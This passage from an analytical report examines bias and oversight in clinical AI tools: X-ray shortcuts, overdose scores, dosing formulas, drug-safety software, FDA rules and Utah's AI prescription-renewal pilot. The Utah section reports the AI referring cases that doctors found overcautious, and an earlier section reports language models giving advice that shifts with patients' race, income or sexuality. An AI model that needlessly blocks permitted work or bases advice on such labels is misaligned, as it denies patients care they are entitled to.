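As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the model scored higher in local tests and lower elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the pneumonia models used an image's hospital as a shortcut, though the researchers could not identify everything that differed between the hospitals. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from the labels, because Mount Sinai's images were counted as positive if a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its results are imprecise.

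A model trained at a single hospital could still have the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify whether every portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

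Testing a model at other hospitals can also miss flaws. Zech and colleagues point out that a model might treat the use of a portable scanner as a sign of pneumonia. Hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for sicker patients, so the model could pass tests in ten hospitals without giving doctors any information about the lungs.

### Language models and poorer countries

A hospital that buys a language model usually cannot inspect its training data, but researchers can change one detail about a patient and see whether the model's advice changes. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the medical facts the same and varying labels such as race, income, housing and sexuality. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often when the patient was described as wealthy.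 They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

That test can detect advice that depends on a label when it should not, but it cannot detect a risk that the model understates. The invented tool at the start of this section would pass because it gives everyone a risk of 10%, whatever their label, even though patients in group B have a risk of 19%. To detect that error, researchers need to know what happened to real patients.

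Such evidence is scarce for low- and middle-income countries. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI evaluations in clinical settings. Every study in the review came from a high-income country, and 91% took place in hospitals or specialist care. The review did not cover all such work, since the paper also mentions evaluations of screening tools in Malawi and Bangladesh. But a clinic in rural Indonesia that wants to buy a risk tool will rarely find results from patients like its own.

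Clinicians in these settings may also lack the tests the tool depends on, since, as Susanto and colleagues note, they may have only basic laboratory results. If the software fills in a missing lactate value with the average from an American hospital, a very ill patient will look closer to average than he is. Even a correct prediction has little value if clinicians can't act on it. Susanto and colleagues give the example of a tool that helps decide which stroke patients need an air ambulance, used in a region without helicopters.

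Adapting a tool to local conditions can work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a language model that reviewed clinicians' decisions in 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The clinic company had adapted the model's instructions to local guidelines and diseases. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinic company ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The overall figures do not show whether every group of patients benefited.

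### Which safeguard would have caught each error

| | Readable model | Explanation | Bedside clinician | Audit by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost tool | Only if the reader asked what it predicts | Unlikely | Corrected a small part | Yes, if it measured illness |
| Oximeter reading in a score | No | No | Only with a blood sample | Yes, with blood samples and skin tone |
| X-ray model | Possibly, if one existed | Partly | Unlikely | Yes, by hospital and department |

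A doctor would have learned more from one line stating that the cost tool predicts next year's spending than from reading its full formula. The formula uses age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, which are all sensible signs of future need, and the absence of race might even have reassured her. Similarly, being able to read how the early warning score is calculated would not help her spot a faulty oximeter, because the calculation itself is correct.

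Explanations added to a risk tool have the same weakness. Suppose a patient in group B receives the predicted risk of 10%, and a SHAP chart shows how much each input contributed to it.

| Item | Contribution to predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6% |
| Raised breathing rate | +3 points |
| Age 71 | +2 points |
| Recent hospital stay | +1 point |
| Normal kidney function | −2 points |
| Prediction | 10% |

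Every item is medically plausible and the sum is right. But one in five patients like this one deteriorates, and the chart does not show the missing nine points because SHAP divides up only the model's prediction. A patient in group A could have an identical chart and a true risk of 9%. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP to compare individual patients from different subgroups because the attributions are not calibrated across populations.

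Heatmaps for the X-ray model highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians had placed metal markers. Cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem, because the researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A heatmap could not show a radiologist what in those regions identified the hospital.

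The clinicians who used the cost tool corrected only a little of its bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with the same score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. Each doctor saw her own patients one at a time and couldn't see who was missing from the list. Similarly, a nurse who doubts an oximeter reading can ask for an arterial blood sample, but a normal reading gives her no reason to doubt it.

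Audits by group work best, provided the auditors compare the tool's predictions with the right outcome. Auditors who checked the cost tool against costs would have passed it. An audit by race might have missed the X-ray model's shortcut, because the groups that mattered were hospitals and departments. Auditors therefore need some idea of what could go wrong before they choose the groups and the outcome, and clinicians can often supply it. A respiratory nurse may know that oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, and a radiographer knows which department inverts its images.

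### Remedies and their limits

Better documentation would help auditors choose. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) published the STANDING Together recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for dataset creators, who should state who is in the data, who is missing and why, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and any known biases. The other 11 are for people who use datasets to build or test tools, who should identify groups at risk of harm, report how the tool performs for them, and explain what they did about any shortfall.

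The recommendations are voluntary, and documenting a gap in a dataset does not supply the missing data. A developer could document a spending dataset perfectly and still train a model to predict cost. Reporting results by group can also produce false alarms, even when the groups are large. If a hospital tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even when the tool works equally well for everyone. It can reduce this problem by naming in advance the few groups it is most worried about and publishing confidence intervals with the results.

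If the tool ranks patients within a group well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. In group B the true odds are 19/81 and the predicted odds are 10/90, so the hospital would multiply each patient's predicted odds by about 2.1. A predicted 10% becomes 19%, a predicted 5% becomes 10%, and a predicted 20% becomes about 35%. The hospital should check the corrected 5% and 20% predictions against its records, because the same multiplier may not fit every risk level. Recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking or repair a bad label, since with a bad label it would only match predictions more closely to the wrong outcome.

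Retraining on local patients can fix weights that do not suit them, but it takes far more data than recalibration does. A hospital with few patients from group B would again get a model fitted mainly to group A. Local data can also contain shortcuts, as in Mount Sinai's two departments.

A hospital can decline to use a tool for groups on which nobody has tested it. This is the safest choice when a wrong score could do serious harm and staff have another way to judge the risk, but it burdens the patients who go without. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede and colleagues studied an eye-screening tool in Thai clinics that rejected 21% of images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Those patients had to see a specialist somewhere else. Excluding a group also means the hospital doesn't collect the data needed to test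 the tool on that group. One solution is to run the tool for these patients without using its scores in their care, as Duke did for everyone before launching Sepsis Watch.

### Whether to use race as an input

The correction for group B works only if the software has data on who belongs to group B. When the groups are racial, the use of that data has long been disputed.

The case against using race is clearest in kidney medicine. For years, laboratories estimated kidney function with a 2009 equation that multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. This adjustment raised an estimate of 18 to almost 21. In the United States, patients can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the adjustment could delay a transplant. It also treated a social category as a fixed biological difference and gave no guidance for patients of mixed ancestry.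 In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race.

The new equation also made errors in the study that introduced it, underestimating kidney function by about 4 units in Black participants and overestimating it by about 4 units in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups.

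*Race adjustments in medical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) makes a case for including race in risk models. It examines models that predict bowel cancer partly from family history. Family history was a weaker predictor for Black participants, probably because their records were less complete. A recorded "no" for family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient. A model that includes race can adjust for this, while a model without it treats every "no" alike and can understate a Black patient's risk.

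Neither banning race as an input nor always including it suits all these cases. The problem with the cost tool was its label. Adding race would have changed little, because the tool's cost predictions were already about right for both groups. For an oximeter, race is a poor substitute for skin tone, which an instrument can measure. Where possible, developers should measure the cause directly, as with cystatin C or skin colour. If they cannot, and leaving race out makes predictions worse for patients already at a disadvantage, there is a reasonable argument for including it and publishing a comparison of both versions by group. Either way, the hospital needs to record race for audits, because a tool that never uses race can still be unfair, and nobody can check this without the data.

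### The records an auditor needs

Suppose a Black patient deteriorates overnight and the ward's risk tool never gives an alert. To find out whether the data were at fault, an auditor needs to rule out other explanations one by one, using a different record for each.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did the software calculate the score correctly? | Software version, threshold, and every score with its time |
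| Were the inputs right? | Values as the software received them, with time, source and device model, plus any blood samples for comparison |
| Did the tool fill in missing values? | A mark on each value that nobody measured |
| Does the tool understate risk for patients like him? | Scores and outcomes for all patients, including those without alerts, with age, sex, ethnicity, language and ward |
| Are the outcomes themselves complete? | Who had the relevant tests, and who did not |
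| Did training cause the error? | The exact label, the make-up of the training data, and results by group |
| Did staff have a chance to correct it? | What the screen showed, and what they did |

If the oximeter showed 95% and a blood sample taken minutes later showed 87%, the auditor has a likely cause for the low risk score and can look for the same device elsewhere in the hospital. If the inputs were right, she has to compare the patient with similar patients, because one patient's deterioration after a low score may just be bad luck.

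Hospitals often lack some of these records. Even in the English oximeter study, 111 of the 848 patients with linked records had no stated ethnic group. If patients with missing data differ from the rest, an audit that leaves them out can be misleading. Linking ethnicity to detailed health records also creates a privacy risk, so the hospital has to limit who can see the combined file.

The supplier usually holds the training data and the label, which is the quantity the tool was built to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source because they had the inputs, scores, outcomes and label, a combination they call rare. With only the scores and outcomes, they could have shown that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but could only have guessed why. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists this tool among cases in which health systems had not clearly settled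 who should validate, monitor and correct the software. A hospital can settle part of this in its contract by requiring the supplier to state the exact label, describe the training patients, and keep old versions of the model so that an auditor can rerun a disputed score.

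## Drug-risk tools for overdose, dosing and side effects

Patients may lose their pain treatment if a tool overstates their overdose risk, and may be left in danger if it understates that risk. Drug-risk tools also differ in how much they leave to human judgement. An overdose score informs a prescriber, a dosing program proposes the prescription, and in Utah an AI system has begun to handle prescription renewals itself.

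### What is public about NarxCare

Bamboo Health has disclosed more about how NarxCare's overdose score works than some critics suggest. Its *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes the score as a logistic regression with nine inputs, all from state prescription records. The total opioid dose over the past year, converted into the equivalent amount of morphine, carries the most weight, at 25% to 30%. The next heaviest inputs are the number of pharmacies used in two years, the two-year opioid dose, the number of prescriptions above a high daily dose, the dose of sedatives and the number of prescribers. The last three inputs count for less than 1% each.

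The overview ranks the inputs but does not give their coefficients, so a doctor cannot recalculate a patient's score. It also mentions a second version with different variables, which may be why Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* refers to ten inputs. The company says its clients receive the inputs and weights. Patients cannot open NarxCare, but they can request their prescription records and ask the state to correct mistakes.

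Sources disagree about what data Bamboo Health has used for its NarxCare scores. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, claims that the scores draw on court records and on criminal and sexual trauma histories. Bamboo Health says NarxCare has never contained such data. But the *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) lists criminal justice data, medical claims and health records among the sources that its predictive scores "may include". The nine inputs published in 2023 include none of these.

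The company also says that more than 20 states use NarxCare, and that more than 40 states and territories use the company to run their prescription databases. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure for NarxCare, 44 of 54 monitoring programmes, but that count may include places that buy only the database service.

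### How well the overdose score works

Bamboo Health trained the first version on more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of an accidental overdose and about 500,000 patients who had not. It later tested the score on a smaller group from another state.

| | Training state, 2013–2016 | Second state, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 57% | 63% |
| Specificity | 81% | 41% |
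| Positive predictive value | 75% | 52% |

In the second state, the score flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not, so at that threshold it was hardly better than chance.

The published positive predictive values, 75% for the training state and 52% for the second dataset, are misleading. The second dataset contained about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not. With the published sensitivity and specificity, the score would flag 252 of those who had died and 18,880 of those who had not, so only about 1.3% of flagged patients would have died. The score would reach 52% if the two groups were equal in size (63 ÷ (63 + 59)), and the 75% fits the same assumption. A prescriber who read these values as the chance that a flagged patient will die of an overdose would greatly overestimate the risk.

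This probably also explains part of a discrepancy that Wang and colleagues found when they built their own models from the company's documentation. Their models' positive predictive values ranged from 1% to 32%, far below the company's 75%. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data. But only about 1% of patients in their California data had the outcome, which would keep the positive predictive value low even for a good model. The California records also didn't show overdoses, so the researchers used the start of medication for opioid addiction as a proxy label. Their result therefore doesn't show that the company's figures are false, and they don't claim that it does.

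Grouping the second state's patients by score gives a clearer picture.

| Overdose score | Died | Did not die | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | 210 | 21,000 | 1.0% |
| 200–499 | 155 | 10,200 | 1.5% |
| 500 or more | 35 | 800 | 4.2% |

These shares depend on how many survivors the company put in the dataset, so they are not real-world risks. The score is somewhat informative, since people who scored 500 or more died about four times as often as those who scored below 200. But more than half of those who died had scored below 200.

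Bamboo Health gives two reasons why the score may have become less accurate. Illegal opioids, which do not appear in prescription records, now cause a larger share of deaths. More patients also take medicines for opioid addiction, which the score counts as part of their opioid dose.

Outside evidence on the overdose score is limited. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies, all from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid-related outcomes to some extent, about as well as simple warning signs. Nobody had published results by patient group or tested whether using the score reduced overdoses. A separate NarxCare score for narcotic use has done somewhat better. CTN Library describes a study in community pharmacies that found it fairly accurate at detecting recent risky opioid use, judged against a World Health Organization questionnaire.

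McElfresh and colleagues contrast NarxCare with STORM, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to choose patients for case reviews. STORM's screen shows a patient's percentage risk, the factors behind it, and steps that might reduce it. Its developers built it with records from more than 1.1 million patients, almost all the veterans who were prescribed an opioid by the health system in 2010. Researchers then used randomised designs to study its effect on patients and on the work of clinics. STORM has faults too, and checks have shown the health system that its predictions are worse for women and for older and non-White veterans.

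### Who may be wrongly flagged

Patients taking buprenorphine or methadone for addiction are the most worrying group. These medicines lower the risk of a fatal overdose, but they can raise the score because they add to the recorded dose. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, the model can't distinguish a danger from its treatment. A pharmacist who refused to dispense these medicines because of a high score could increase the patient's risk of overdose.

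Other patients see many prescribers for innocent reasons. Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center, interviewed for *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), gave the examples of people treated in group practices and people with complex illnesses who need several specialists. The company's own overview describes a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotic score of 671. It says that staff turnover at a clinic or poor access to regular care could explain his record.

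The narcotic score can also exceed zero for someone who has never had an opioid. In another of the company's examples, a woman who takes only sedatives gets a narcotic score of 30, because Bamboo Health wants to warn prescribers about the danger of combining sedatives with opioids. The company publishes the full method for this score, with a worked example, but a busy pharmacist could still easily read the 30 as evidence of past opioid use.

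The overdose score can come with a list of its main contributing factors, which helps if the clinician follows them up. If the list includes "many prescribers", for example, she can check whether the prescribers all work at one clinic. She cannot check the score's calibration, and the company gives conflicting accounts of what a score means. The 2023 overview describes it as an indicator of the likelihood of an accidental overdose death, but the current question-and-answer page says it "does not predict" one.

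Bamboo Health warns clinicians never to use a score as the sole reason for refusing a drug. Unless the clinic or pharmacy chain checks what its staff do, that warning does little for a patient whose doctor has already refused. Lynn Webster, a senior fellow at the Center for U.S. Policy, says in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* that overstated risks can lead doctors to cut doses abruptly or abandon patients, which may raise the risk of overdose. A pharmacy chain could look for such harm by counting refusals at each score level and following up with a sample of the patients.

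### The petitions to the FDA

Webster's organisation petitioned the FDA in 2023 to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and have it taken off the market. The FDA rejected the petition that July as outside the scope of its petition process, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The agency did not rule on whether NarxCare is a device. Inside Health Policy reported that the FDA would look into the information the group had supplied.

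In spring 2025, the Doctor Patient Forum, a non-profit group for people with pain, filed a second petition. It asked the agency to decide whether NarxCare is a device, write clear rules for risk scores, and make companies disclose their methods for independent review. The public sent more than 1,000 comments. Bamboo Health maintains that NarxCare falls under the exemption Congress created for some decision support software.

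Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that NarxCare was still escaping review before sale. They consider this inconsistent with FDA guidance, which classifies software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition as a device.

### Insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital

A dosing tool's output is easier to judge than an overdose score, because an expert can say what dose she would have given. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai began using an opaque model that recommends insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians can click on a dose to see the ten items that contributed most to it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool with eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients.

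The clinicians chose doses first without help, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week separated the rounds. The researchers measured how far each choice was from the dose three specialists had agreed on.

| | No help | Dose advice | Dose advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

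The difference between no help and the full system was statistically significant, and clinicians with one to three years of experience got most of the benefit. Adding the explanation to the dose advice raised confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. Clinicians always completed the rounds in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the same cases. The average gain of a quarter of a unit is small, since most insulin pens measure whole or half units. It could still matter if it came from preventing a few large errors, but the average does not show whether it did.

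He and colleagues argue that explanations may be indispensable in some settings. Their results only weakly support this, and the way they built the explanations is also a problem. Their method resembles SHAP but also gives credit to pairs of inputs. When specialists found that some explanations contradicted medical knowledge, the team added penalties that pushed the explanations towards medically sensible answers, without changing the dosing model itself.

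In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, while the revised one listed it as a reason to raise the dose. The revision makes better medical sense, but the original may have revealed a real flaw in the dosing model. Specialists rated 74% of items in the final explanations as fully correct, up from 53%, but this measures agreement with doctors, not faithfulness to the model. A hospital that wants to find a model's mistakes should keep the uncorrected explanations for its auditors.

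Without telling the clinicians, the team also scrambled the explanations for ten cases. The system's benefit, measured by accuracy and confidence together, shrank and in some cases reversed. This effect was strongest among junior clinicians, who had also gained the most from good explanations. The team did not alter the dose advice itself, so this test doesn't show whether an explanation would help anyone catch a wrong dose.

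### Warfarin and the missing gene variants

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, and the right dose varies widely between people. Part of the variation comes from two genes. CYP2C9 affects how fast the body clears the drug, and VKORC1 affects how sensitive the patient is to it. The COAG trial (Kimmel et al., 2013) randomly assigned 1,015 American patients to starting doses from one of two formulas. One used clinical facts such as age and body size, and the other added the two genes.

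Over the first four weeks, patients in both groups spent about 45% of the time with their blood clotting in the target range. The genetic information made dosing worse for Black patients, who made up 27% of the trial. They spent 35.2% of the time in the target range with the genetic formula and 43.5% without it.

The most likely reason is that the formula included two CYP2C9 variants that are common in people of European descent, \*2 and \*3, but left out others that are more common in people of African descent, such as \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11. A widely used formula of this type, published by Gage and colleagues in 2008, multiplies the dose by about 0.67 for one copy of \*3. Suppose a patient would otherwise need 5 mg a day, but one copy of \*8 lowers his need to 4 mg. A formula that includes only \*2 and \*3 would treat his clearance as normal and recommend 5 mg.

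Anyone could have read this formula, and every term in it was correct, but it omitted the other variants. Only a reader who already knew about them would have noticed. An explanation of the patient's dose would have listed "no \*2 or \*3 variant" as a sound reason for not reducing it. The trial's overall result would also have hidden the harm if the researchers had not planned to analyse Black patients separately.

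Later formulas added the missing variants and another genetic marker that affects warfarin dose in African Americans. In 2017, the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium, which writes guidelines on genetic tests and drugs, advised doctors to dose patients of African ancestry by clinical factors alone if the laboratory has not tested for the additional variants. It is sensible for a genetic dosing tool to give no recommendation in that case. The newer formulas predict the eventual dose better for these patients, but that is weaker evidence than a trial showing fewer clots and bleeds. GIFT, a large trial published in 2017, found fewer such events with genetic dosing, but about nine in ten of its patients were White.

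### Finding side effects after approval

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so companies and regulators keep collecting reports of suspected reactions after a drug is on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Software removes duplicate reports, identifies the drug and the reaction in each one, and flags which reports a person should read first. It also searches for signals, which are combinations of a drug and a reaction that appear more often than expected.

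Suppose a database has 200 reports about a new drug, and 12 (6%) mention liver injury. If 1% of reports about all other drugs mention it, the ratio is 6, which would usually prompt an investigation. If four of the 12 turn out to be duplicates, the share falls to 8 in 196 and the ratio to about 4. These figures don't measure a patient's risk, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble. News coverage can also lead more people to file reports.

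Some ranking models use formulas that people can read. One is vigiRank, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's database. It combines the ratio with features such as how recent and detailed the reports are. A safety reviewer also has to be able to trace a signal back to the original reports, see which ones the software merged as duplicates, and compare the facts it extracted with the reporter's own words. If a language model's summary wrongly places a rise in liver enzymes after the first dose instead of before it, evidence in the drug's favour becomes evidence against it. The reviewer also needs the software version and the comparison group so that a colleague can repeat the calculation.

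In 2025, a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators and companies together to write guidance on drug safety, published a report on AI in pharmacovigilance. The group recommends matching the amount of human oversight to the risk of the task. For some tasks a person should check each output before anyone acts on it, and for others it may be enough to monitor the system as a whole. The group also asks organisations to test models on realistic data, be open about where they use AI, protect patients' privacy, check for unfair results and settle who is accountable.

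Monitoring the whole system is difficult when the important cases are rare. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 reports, of which 300 describe serious reactions, and marks 1,000 as urgent. It catches 294 of the serious ones and leaves six among the other 9,000. A reviewer who reads a random 500 of those 9,000 has about a 71% chance of finding none of the six. She would do better to mix known serious cases into the reports the model sorts and count how many it catches, or to sample mainly from reports with unusual wording, where the model is more likely to fail.

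### The FDA's framework for AI evidence about drugs

Companies also use AI to produce evidence for regulators about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on how to judge such evidence. It does not cover AI used only to discover drugs or reduce office work. Under the draft, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will be considered alongside it. The company then assesses the model's risk, plans and carries out tests suited to that risk, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

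Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. The same software can therefore be low-risk in one trial and high-risk in another.

The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, everyone stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model's influence on the decision is high because its output alone determines who leaves. The consequence of an error is also high because a participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction outside hospital. The model is therefore high-risk and needs strong evidence.

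Strong evidence is hard to get in such a case. If the test data contain ten people who had the reaction and the model catches all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would miss still runs up to about 31%. The draft allows the company to collect more data, change the model, or give the model less influence. For instance, participants might go home only if a blood test and a doctor's assessment agree with the model. The company could also reduce the danger of a mistake by having participants stay near the hospital with a monitor. If none of this is enough, the company has to narrow the intended use or give it up.

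The framework comes closest to the view that tested performance matters most, because it does not forbid opaque models. Unlike a general demand for accuracy, it gives a reason to ask for more proof in one setting than in another. But much depends on describing a model's influence on decisions honestly. A company could call a model advisory because a doctor signs each decision, even if the doctor agrees with it every time.

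The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, when the FDA had not yet finalised the guidance. The principles repeat the guidance's emphasis on risk and context of use, and cover a medicine's whole life, from early research to monitoring after approval. Two of them directly concern oversight. Developers should test the complete system, including how people work with the AI, and should tell users and patients in plain language about its performance, limits and updates. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much testing is enough, leaving that to later guidance.

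### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient answers questions online, and the system reviews their prescription history and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, it is not allowed to renew painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections.

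In Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI system can send renewals in that class straight to a pharmacy. In the terms of the FDA's framework, which does not apply to the pilot, the model's influence is moderate at first and very high once the checks stop. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived its own rules and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

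TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the results the state published after five months. The figures below are the percentages expressed per 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | Requests | What the doctor decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed with 655, wanted more information for 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | Agreed with 193, found 87 overcautious |

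Without the doctors' checks, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal even though a doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Most of those renewals might have been harmless, but the published percentages do not show the most important number, which is how many would have been dangerous.

The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they would not have known about a patient's new rash if the system never asked about it. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, a clinician has to work out whether the medicine is the cause. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may also be more inclined to agree with it. The test would be fairer if some doctors questioned patients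 themselves without seeing the recommendation.

A check of 250 renewals can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If one in 500 renewals in some class were dangerous, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 250 included no dangerous ones. Doctronic told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but the company did that review itself, and the cases came from urgent care rather than renewals.

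Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after the launch, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is a fresh clinical decision, in which somebody has to check for side effects, new drug interactions, and whether the medicine still works. The state's AI office replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation at that stage, and that the system could not change a treatment or start a new one.

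The case for the pilot is that patients are also at risk when they run out of a blood pressure drug because they cannot get an appointment. To weigh that benefit against the errors, the state would have to compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits among patients who use the system and similar patients who do not. Michelle Mello of Stanford University has also warned that a supplier may change its software substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Utah could address this by restarting the count of 250 after any major update and having doctors keep reviewing a random sample of renewals for as long as the system runs.

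## What regulators require clinicians to be told and able to do

Rules in the United States and the European Union cover what people must know about a medical risk tool and whether they can overrule it, but neither bans opaque tools. In the US, medical device law determines which tools the FDA reviews before sale. Certification rules have required suppliers of health-record software to disclose facts about their predictive tools, and civil rights law forbids hospitals from using tools in ways that discriminate. The EU has put most of its requirements into one law, the AI Act, but the parts that matter most for clinical risk tools don't apply until the end of 2027 or later.

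### Decision support that US law exempts

Software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in US law, so its maker has to meet FDA requirements, which often include a review before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets all of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
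2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly is outside the exemption.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

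The fourth criterion matters most for opaque tools. It makes the clinician the safeguard, so the FDA does not have to check the software if she can check the reasons for a recommendation.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the criteria. It recommends that suppliers meet the fourth criterion by stating the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients, and by listing the inputs and how to obtain them. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind the tool and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the screen should show relevant facts, such as which expected inputs are missing.

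One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects. A hypothetical program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its labelling states its purpose, intended users and patients, and summarises its performance. Clinicians have plenty of time to consider the advice. The FDA would still class the program as a device because the supplier has not fully disclosed the inputs, shown that the training and validation data were independent, or described the mix of sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. Another reason is that clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced a recommendation.

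Counting the last of these as a failing comes close to requiring an added explanation. But the FDA applies the same standard to complex and proprietary software as to simple formulas, so an opaque model can qualify if its supplier provides enough background. The guidance doesn't set a test for whether the list of influential variables accurately reflects the model's calculation.

A supplier can also skip the fourth criterion and seek FDA authorisation instead. It then has to satisfy the FDA that the tool is safe and effective, but it doesn't have to make the tool reviewable by a doctor. In effect, testing takes the place of the clinician's understanding that the exemption relies on. That testing is often less than London, who compared AI tools with drugs, would want. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled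 devices by the end of 2025, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its new guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The new guidance replaced the 2022 guidance of the same name, which was stricter in several respects.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
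| Risk score | A score for a specific disease always fails the third criterion | No such general statement. The examples turn on how soon the event might happen and what data the software uses |
| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | More likely when software gives a single answer or time is short | More likely when time is short |

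In 2022, the FDA reasoned that a doctor who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without looking further than one who sees a list. The new guidance omits this argument. The evidence for it was mixed at best, since the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues accepted wrong advice more often from a list of five diagnoses than from a single one. Suppliers could also benefit under the old rule from padding a list with options no doctor would choose.

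The change on time-critical software is smaller than it looks. Software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and that the agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

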